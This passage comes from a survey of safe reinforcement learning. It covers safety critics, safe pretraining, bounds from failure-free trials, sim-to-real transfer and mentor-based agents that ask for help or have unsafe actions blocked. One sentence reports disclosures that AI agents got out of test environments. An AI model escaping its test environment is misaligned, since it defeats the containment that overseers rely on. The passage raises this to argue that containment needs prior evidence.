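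Safety critics now predict failures further ahead. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, note that a walking robot rarely falls at the moment of its mistake. It may scuff a foot and be unable to recover several steps later. Their critic predicts the chance that the robot will stay up for a chosen number of steps. They train several critics and average only the lowest predictions. If five critics predict 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, the overall average is 0.89, but the average of the lowest two is 0.75.

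Any such critic can forget what leads to a fall once the robot seldom falls, because it has few recent falls to learn from. Ju and colleagues address this by keeping failures in a separate store and drawing a fixed share of every training batch from it.

A filter also replaces the separate recovery policy. It changes each proposed action as little as possible while limiting how fast the critic's safety score can fall. If the score is 3, the minimum is 1 and the permitted loss is a tenth of the margin between them, the next score must be at least 2.8. The policy trains with the filter on and learns to propose actions that need little correction. A simulated four-legged robot fell less often under pushes, noisy motors and rough ground, and earned about as much reward as with competing methods. Looking further ahead gave earlier warnings, but made the critic harder to train and sometimes too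 cautious.

### Pretraining for safety

An agent that practises separately from the real task can do most of its failing before the task begins. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) use a simple version of this approach in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. An agent practises for 4,000 episodes on a small grid where hitting a moving obstacle does no harm, and a classifier learns which situations tend to lead to a collision within two steps. On larger grids with a different layout, the agent explores freely until the classifier detects danger, then follows a safe policy written by the designer, such as waiting or stepping out of the obstacle's path. It had significantly fewer collisions than an agent without this protection. The best version of the classifier was right 92% of the time and had an F1 score (which combines missed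 dangers and false alarms) of 0.83. If misses and false alarms were equally common, it missed about one dangerous situation in six.

In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) have the agent learn the safe policy as well. They chose two simulated systems, a pole on a cart and a drone, that fail if the agent does nothing. In the first phase, the agent learns only to return to a stable condition, such as an upright and nearly motionless pole. The simulator can start the agent in any situation, and the agent practises for 2 million steps on the cart and 2.5 million on the drone.

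In the second phase, a new policy learns to reach different positions while the first acts as a safety policy. The agent predicts how many steps the safety policy would need to return to a stable condition, averaging over the worst 10% of predicted outcomes. On the cart, the safety policy takes over when this number rises above 70 and hands back control when it falls below 30. It also takes over if the agent predicts that the system will come too close to its limits.

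| | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 9 |
| Steps per run in the second phase | 500,000 | 1 million |
| Mistakes in the worst run | 27 | 7 |
| Mistakes in the best runs | 0 | 0 |
| Goals reached | About 70%, compared with 98% without protection | Almost as many as without protection |

Part of the loss on the cart came from goals near the ends of the track, which the safety policy kept it from reaching. Lowering both thresholds to 30 eliminated mistakes in every run, but the cart reached very few goals. With both at 70, mistakes were very common. On the drone, equal thresholds worked best, so a designer can't simply copy settings from one machine to another.

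The physics and the safety policy's skill have to carry over between phases. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues compare the agent to a hiker, whose sense of balance works on unfamiliar ground because falling works the same way everywhere. A pole likewise tips the same way at any point on the track. Both phases used the same simulator, so the physics could not change between them.

The safety policy's skill did not always transfer to the second phase. With the 70 and 30 thresholds, every mistake on the cart happened while the safety policy was in control. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed sharply just beforehand, which suggests that the exploring policy had led the cart into situations the safety policy had hardly practised. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues suggest treating such differences as a warning and continuing to train the safety policy in the second phase. The continued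 training seems more important, because a warning does little good if the safety policy hasn't learned how to respond.

### What a record without failures can prove

One of the four safety policies for the cart made no mistakes in any of its three runs. An episode without a mistake lasts 500 steps, so this record covers 3,000 episodes. If each episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of N episodes without a failure is

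(1 − p)ᴺ

If the failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N trials is 5% when p is about 3/N. So after N trials without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. Here N is 3,000, which gives a bound of 0.1% per episode. At that rate, the next 1,000 episodes would include one failure on average.

Even this figure is too favourable. The exploring policy was changing throughout, so the 3,000 episodes were not repeated trials of the same behaviour. Picking the best of four safety policies after seeing the results is also misleading, when the worst made more than 25 mistakes in a run. A fair test would choose the policy first, stop its learning, and then count failures in new trials.

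Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. A single failure raises the requirement.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |

The agent also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure. If the rate is 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

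Running 300,000 one-minute trials on a physical robot takes 208 days without a break. Published experiments are far smaller. Vignola and colleagues trained a race car for 225 learning episodes in total. Even if all of them had been identical and free of failures, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below 1.3%. A simulator can run 300,000 trials quickly, but they only bound the failure rate in the simulator.

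### From the simulator to the physical robot

Engineers usually prepare a policy for differences between simulation and reality by domain randomization, training it in many versions of the simulator with different friction, masses and other properties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can be unsafe. The policy has to meet its cost limit only on average across the versions, and as with Vignola and colleagues' sampled models, the average can be low even when the cost is high in the version closest to reality. Every version may also be wrong in the same way.

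They prove that the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus

γ·L·D/(1 − γ)

where D is the average distance between simulated and real outcomes of a single step, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average error of 0.01 per step can add about 1 to the total cost. The designer would then have to keep the simulated cost below 4 to guarantee a real cost below 5.

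Nobody can measure D without data from the real robot, so As and colleagues estimate it from how much several versions of the simulator disagree about the next state. At each step, the algorithm adds a multiple of the variance of their predictions to the cost, so the policy learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends heavily on the unknown properties. Disagreement rose sharply when a four-legged robot stumbled or flipped over. On two kinds of physical robot, policies trained this way met their safety limits from the first trial, while policies trained with standard domain randomization often did not.

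This is good evidence that the penalty helps when the simulator's errors resemble the variations the designer included. The guarantee assumes the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the true error. If every version leaves out the same thing, such as a loose cable that can catch a leg, their predictions agree and the penalty is close to zero, much as with Khan and Šiljak's networks on the slippery floor.

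Training only in simulation can also leave a lot of reward unachieved. Wendl and colleagues' race car earned much more reward when it continued learning on the physical track, protected by a fallback policy.

### When practice itself does harm

A simulated crash harms nobody, but some practice takes place outside a simulator. The 649 violations that Thananjeyan and colleagues collected on the surgical robot were physical contacts with plastic obstacles. These contacts were acceptable because the obstacles were only there for the experiment, whereas the same contacts with a patient would not be. The failures an agent most needs to predict are often too harmful to allow, so it has to learn about them from simulations or milder accidents.

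*Learning to be Safe* (2020), which also trains a safety critic before the real task, has the agent deliberately try a wide range of unsafe actions during practice. This gives the critic varied examples, but the agent takes its most dangerous actions while it is still learning what is dangerous. Its own caution can't keep practice safe, so a padded floor, a cage, a limit on motor power or some other safeguard has to contain its mistakes.

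For software agents, a test environment plays this role, but failures there do little harm only as long as the agent can't affect anything outside it. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that year that AI agents had got out of test environments. A designer who relies on a test environment to limit the harm from failures therefore needs separate evidence, before practice begins, that it will contain the agent.

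## What a mentor adds, and what it costs

An agent that cannot practise safely may still be able to ask a mentor for help. No agent that learns only by acting can solve the Heaven or Hell problem, but an agent can solve it with one answer from a person who knows which action leads to the trap. Asking lets the agent learn what to do in a state without first experiencing what can go wrong there. The agent must then decide when to ask, because it saves the mentor little work if it needs an answer at every step.

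### How one answer covers many states

Plaut and colleagues study this decision in their paper on avoiding catastrophe. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who demonstrates an action for that input. The agent learns only from these demonstrations, and its score is its chance of surviving the whole run.

An answer would be of little use if it applied only to the exact input the agent asked about. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume what they call local generalization:

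|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the action the mentor would take on input x, and μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action y on input x. Suppose L is 0.1 and a pilot has told a drone to land in a crosswind of 10. If the drone also lands at 10.5 without asking, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most 0.05 lower than if it had asked again.

This assumption concerns only the actions the mentor would take, so it can hold where reward changes abruptly. A mentor who tells a rover to turn back one metre from a cliff would also want it to turn back at half a metre, even though driving the same distance forward might be harmless from the first point and fatal from the second. The assumption fails if the mentor leaves very little margin. If the mentor tells the rover to drive 98 centimetres forward from one metre away, the rover will go over the edge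 if it does the same from 5 centimetres closer.

### When occasional questions are not enough

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions is sublinear in the number of steps, T, the agent's worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. In that worst case, catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor would have been sure to avoid it. This holds even if the agent knows L and all the inputs in advance.

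The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and the other carries a risk that is zero at the edges and rises towards the middle as fast as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the perfectly safe action can differ from one section to the next, and an answer in one section gives no information about its neighbours.

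Take a million inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, with L = 1, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. The wrong action has an average risk of 0.0025%. The agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. The risks add up to 11.25, which leaves about a 1 in 77,000 chance of survival.

Adding sections would not always make the problem harder, because the risk can rise less within a narrower section. With a million sections, an agent that was wrong at every step would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving. The proof requires the number of sections to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T, which is possible whenever the number of questions is sublinear in T.

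### How an agent can become self-sufficient

The counter-example works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues' positive result therefore assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn by ordinary standards. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make.

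The alternative is a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which the policies can produce every combination of answers. A threshold on slope has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold can make a gentle slope unsafe and a steeper one safe. But its Littlestone dimension is infinite on a continuous scale. When only the VC dimension is finite, the inputs must also be smooth, meaning no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If σ is 0.1, the next input has at most a 10% chance of falling in any given 1% of the input space.

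The algorithm gives each policy in the class a weight. At each step, it picks a policy at random in proportion to the weights and looks at the action that policy proposes. It then asks for help in two situations:

- It asks on a small random sample of steps and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. This limits how often the agent's action differs from the mentor's.
- It asks whenever the input is far from every recorded input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. This limits how dangerous each difference can be.

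With n-dimensional inputs, and ignoring logarithms and other factors, the regret over T steps shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For a million one-dimensional inputs, the agent makes roughly 100 mistakes, each adding about 0.01% risk, for a total of 1%. It asks roughly 100,000 questions, or one every ten steps. As T grows, both the regret and the share of steps with questions go to zero.

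Unlike Liaw and Plaut's abstaining agent, this agent doesn't need to know L, but it must measure distances between inputs accurately. It also needs local generalization. If any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, which Plaut and colleagues prove is impossible in general, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### Earning reward where mistakes are permanent

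Survival is rarely an agent's only goal. In their later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to MDPs with infinitely many states, irreversible moves and no resets. They do this through three reductions, each of which turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one:

1. Start with a learner that sees the correct answer after every step, and let it learn only from about k randomly chosen steps on which the agent asks. If the learner's regret over k steps is R(k), its regret over all T steps is at most (T/k)·R(k).
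2. Follow this learner in familiar states, and ask if the nearest recorded state with the same answer is more than ε away. Each remaining mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. Use the same agent in an MDP. Its regret there is at most T + 1 times the total added risk.

The nine slope rules from the discussion of abstaining have a Littlestone dimension of 3, so a learner that sees every answer makes at most 3 mistakes. If T is 100 million and the agent asks on a million random steps, it makes at most 300 mistakes on average. If L is 1 and ε is 0.0001, these mistakes add 0.03 to the risk, and the regret in an MDP is about 3 million, or 3% of the most reward the agent could earn.

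The last reduction needs no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. They assume that copying an answer from a nearby state changes the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. The sum of these changes limits how likely the agent is to end up somewhere the mentor would have avoided, and the agent loses at most T even if it falls into a trap.

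The paper sets k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of mistakes then grows as T^(1/(2n+2)), and multiplying by ε gives a total risk of T^(−1/(2n+2)). The third reduction multiplies this by T, so regret grows as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The number of questions grows at the same rate. The next table leaves out constants and logarithms. Its percentages apply to both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question.

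| Dimensions, n | Exponent | Share when T = 100 million | T needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.6% | 10¹² |
| 3 | 7/8 | 10% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 43% | 10⁴⁴ |

Even with ten sensor readings, which is few for a robot, the agent would still be asking the mentor for help on nearly half of its steps after 100 million steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm requires too much computation for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions, since the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space one answer at a time.

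The agent also learns nothing from reward. It therefore has no way to discover that some action earns more than the mentor's.

### Asking when beliefs disagree

In earlier theories, the agent decides when to ask the mentor based on its beliefs instead of distances between states. Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a possible MDP and how the advisor (Kosoy's term for the mentor) would behave in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action in every state.

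The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans as if it were true. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers plausible. If not, it delegates the choice to the advisor. With the two unlabelled switches, each switch is a trap under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates once. When the advisor presses the right-hand switch, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that it is the trap.

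Kosoy measures the length of a run by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, those powers are 1,000 and 10, before multiplying by other factors. Regret is measured against the best policy, so the agent can end up much better than its advisor. But the true hypothesis has to be on the list, and the regret bound grows as the 1.5th power of the list's length, so 100 hypotheses multiply it by 1,000.

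Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose as an alternative to exploring until destruction, can consider all computable environments. It asks the mentor with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from watching. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it can learn only a finite amount. If it starts 20 bits short of certainty, for example, it can expect at most 200 answers that each provide a tenth of a bit. The probability of asking therefore goes to zero, and Mentee's value from its current position is eventually at least as high as the mentor's.

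In the grid-world experiment, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor did. The theory still doesn't guarantee safety, because Mentee relies on its own predictions whenever it isn't asking, and a wrong prediction can lead it into a trap.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness. The agent collects its most probable models of the world until their total probability reaches β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst case, and it always asks if the worst case for every policy is zero.

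This agent can avoid a disaster that its designers never thought to describe. For any event that has not yet happened, the agent's data can't rule out a world that matches the real one until the event and then never gives reward again. If β is high enough to include that world, the agent assigns the event a worst-case value of zero and either does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's proof about asymptotically optimal agents used the opposite imaginary world, in which one more crossing of a ledge brought endless reward.

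The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world and c is the initial probability of the world with the disaster divided by w. If w is one in a million and c is one in a thousand, keeping this risk below 5% requires an agent that ignores no more than one part in 20 billion of its beliefs. Cohen and Hutter note that a period of following the mentor first would make w larger. The guarantee covers only events in a chosen complexity class, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models. The agent also treats beneficial novelties with the same suspicion as harmful ones.

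In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and colleagues (2019) use a different kind of help, in which the agent proposes a policy and asks for a rollout showing what would happen if it followed that policy. Over T steps in a large class of MDPs, the agent needs about ln T rollout steps and has about √T of what they call active regret. For a million steps, that is about 14 rollout steps and an active regret of 1,000, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues point out that both bounds become linear in T in the worst case, because they depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. Without an accurate simulator, producing the rollouts also means taking the risk on another machine.

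### Blocking dangerous actions

A mentor can also let the agent choose its own actions and intervene only when it is about to do something dangerous. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) had a person oversee an agent for four hours as it learned to play Atari games. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions about which actions to block, and it took over the supervision. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting the agent's learning. An ordinary agent failed to avoid them because it forgot what it had learned about them.

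Saunders and colleagues designed the second program because constant human supervision would take too much time. If an agent needs 10 million actions to learn a game and a person takes half a second to check each one, the checks would take 1,389 hours, or about 35 working weeks. In four hours, the same person can check only 28,800 actions. The imitating program has to generalise from these to everything the agent does later, and nothing guarantees that it will recognise a new danger.

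Cohen and colleagues consider blocking the better method if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes so little with the agent. But they expect that in complex environments a mentor will often avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A pilot may never make a particular combination of control movements because it would never occur to her, so she may not see the danger when an agent begins it. In that case it is safer to ask the pilot what she would do than whether she objects.

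### Comparing the guarantees

The next table compares the mentor-based methods with three that work without a mentor. In the traps column, "yes" means the guarantee still holds if some mistakes are permanent.

| Method | Prior knowledge | What the agent sees after declining to act | Standard of comparison | Traps | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaw and Plaut, abstaining | L, the noise level, a safe default, a policy that works on familiar inputs | The next input | The better of abstaining and following the policy | No, but losses are unbounded | Sublinear regret |
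| Murali and colleagues, safe seed | L, some safe states, the result of every move | Measurements from states already accepted as safe | Best policy within the certified region | Yes, outside that region | Probably no unsafe state, and nearly the best reward |
| Stradi and colleagues, fallback policy | A policy with known slack | The fallback policy's rewards and costs | Best policy within the cost limit | No, because episodes restart | Sublinear regret, with expected cost probably within the limit in every episode |
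| Plaut and colleagues, survival | A class of policies that includes the mentor's | The mentor's action | Mentor | Yes | Total regret and rate of asking go to zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, MDPs | The same | The mentor's action and the next state | Mentor | Yes | Sublinear regret and questions |
| Kosoy | A finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth | The advisor's action and the next state | Best policy | Yes | Sublinear regret and few delegations |
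| Cohen and colleagues, Mentee | A prior that includes the true world and mentor | The mentor's action and its result | Mentor, from the agent's current position | Yes, but Mentee may enter one | Eventually at least matches the mentor |
| Cohen and Hutter | The same | The same | The same | Yes | The same, and probably causes no unprecedented event |
| Maillard and colleagues | A finite set of states | What its proposed policy would lead to | Active regret | Yes | About √T regret in some MDPs |

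Judged only by how fast regret grows, the agent without a mentor seems to do better. For one-dimensional inputs, the main term in Liaw and Plaut's bound for this agent grows as T^(2/3), compared with T^(3/4) for Plaut and colleagues' MDP result. Over a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000.

Comparing the two agents' regret is misleading because each is measured against a different policy. Suppose the abstaining drone's existing policy earns 0.1 per step and an experienced pilot would earn 0.9. With an average regret of 0.01, the abstaining drone earns 0.09 per step. With an average regret of 0.03, the drone that asks the pilot earns 0.87. If the pilot were incompetent, the abstaining drone could easily earn more.

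The models also differ in how much harm a mistake does. A mistake can spoil the rest of the run in an MDP but not in a contextual bandit, which is why Plaut and colleagues' third reduction multiplies the risk by T. Kosoy's exponent doesn't include n because the number of states is finite, but that number can still be large. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each produce 10 billion states.

### One strange input, two agents

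Suppose that during a run of 500,000 steps, the drone meets a crosswind of 40, far stronger than any it has flown in. Liaw and Plaut's agent stays on the ground because the wind is outside its trusted radius of 13.1. It gains no information by doing so, and therefore stays on the ground again the next time the wind is 40.

An agent with a mentor asks that mentor, the pilot, what to do. The pilot may tell it to stay on the ground, fly as usual, or do something else, such as fly low behind a row of buildings. The agent records the answer, as a KWIK learner does, and can reuse it without asking again.

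The pilot's answer covers only a narrow range of winds. For a run of this length, Plaut and colleagues' later algorithm treats two winds as similar only if they differ by less than 0.0014, so it will probably ask again at 40.5. In the earlier example with Cauchy-distributed winds, the abstaining agent could miss a reward of 24,200 by staying on the ground, while the agent with a mentor could need nearly that many answers. Asking is worthwhile only if the reward from the flight outweighs the pilot's time spent answering.

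Neither agent learns what would have happened if it had flown against the pilot's advice. If the pilot is overcautious, Plaut and colleagues' agent will be overcautious too.

### Fallback policies as hidden mentors

Some apparently mentor-free methods start with a safe seed or fallback policy that somebody had to supply, so their agents may simply have consulted a mentor once, before learning began.

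There is a strong case that a fallback policy counts as a mentor. A mentor is anything that can give the agent an action for its current state, and a complete policy can do this in every state, instantly and for free. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a "known-safe policy we would like to improve". Mentee could likewise learn from an older program that people trust. When SOOPER reverts to its prior policy halfway through an episode, it acts much like an agent that hands over to a person. Kosoy's two ways of transferring human knowledge to an agent, described earlier, also seem to differ mainly in when the transfer happens.

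The case is weaker for a safe seed. Identifying one safe square on a grid of 1,600 takes about 11 bits, while specifying a policy that chooses among four directions in every square takes 3,200. Starting from that one square, Murali and colleagues' rover works out which other squares are safe from its own measurements and a Lipschitz constant. Sometimes the seed doesn't come from an expert. For example, a rover that has stood undamaged at its landing site for a week has good evidence that the site is safe.

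A mentor can respond to situations that nobody foresaw, whereas a designer who supplies knowledge in advance has to guess what the agent will need. A fallback policy outputs an action in every state, but its designers may have tested it in only a few. If the drone's fallback policy was never tested in a crosswind of 40, its output there isn't advice in the way the pilot's is. The program that imitated Saunders and colleagues' human overseer is an intermediate case, since it was trained on four hours of the overseer's real decisions but had no way to refer new ones to the overseer.

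It seems fair to call a fallback policy a mentor if it is safe from every state the agent might reach. A safe seed is better described as prior knowledge, because the agent extends it mostly on its own. This distinction matters when people claim that an agent explores safely without help. If experts spent years developing its fallback policy, the agent saves them time during learning but still relies on their expertise.

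### The costs of real mentors

The theories assume that the mentor answers before the agent has to act. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis did not always get prompt answers. The cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays contributed to congestion.

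Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars generally stop and ask for help when unsure. He attributed the disruption to an "operational management failure", not to the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to address how operators use remote assistance.

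Mentors can be overloaded even if agents rarely ask for help on average, because many agents can meet the same unfamiliar situation at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes 30 seconds. That keeps about eight people busy, so a staff of 20 can normally keep up. If a power cut raises the rate to five questions per car an hour, 5,000 questions arrive each hour and the staff can answer only 2,400. After an hour, a new question has to wait about 65 minutes. Sharing answers between cars would help only where one answer applies to many junctions.

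Mentors also make mistakes, and regret measured against the mentor doesn't include them. A mentor with a 0.001% risk of catastrophe per step has only about a 0.005% chance of surviving a million steps, yet an agent that matches this mentor has no regret. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application.

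Occasional mistakes by the mentor are a separate problem, because Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy. If a tired pilot gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, 100,000 answers include about 1,000 errors, and the agent may reuse each of them in similar winds. Kosoy's agent is even more sensitive, because it discards the true hypothesis if the advisor even once takes an action which that hypothesis rules out.

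Some tasks have no competent mentor. Nobody has driven on most of Mars, for example, and an expert's confident guess about unfamiliar ground may be worse than admitting ignorance. None of the methods in the table lets the mentor reply "I don't know", although a real mentor sometimes should. An agent that received this reply would need a safe default, as it does while waiting for an answer. Stopping to wait is not always safe, because a taxi that stops at a dark junction blocks the road, whereas a drone on the ground can wait for hours.
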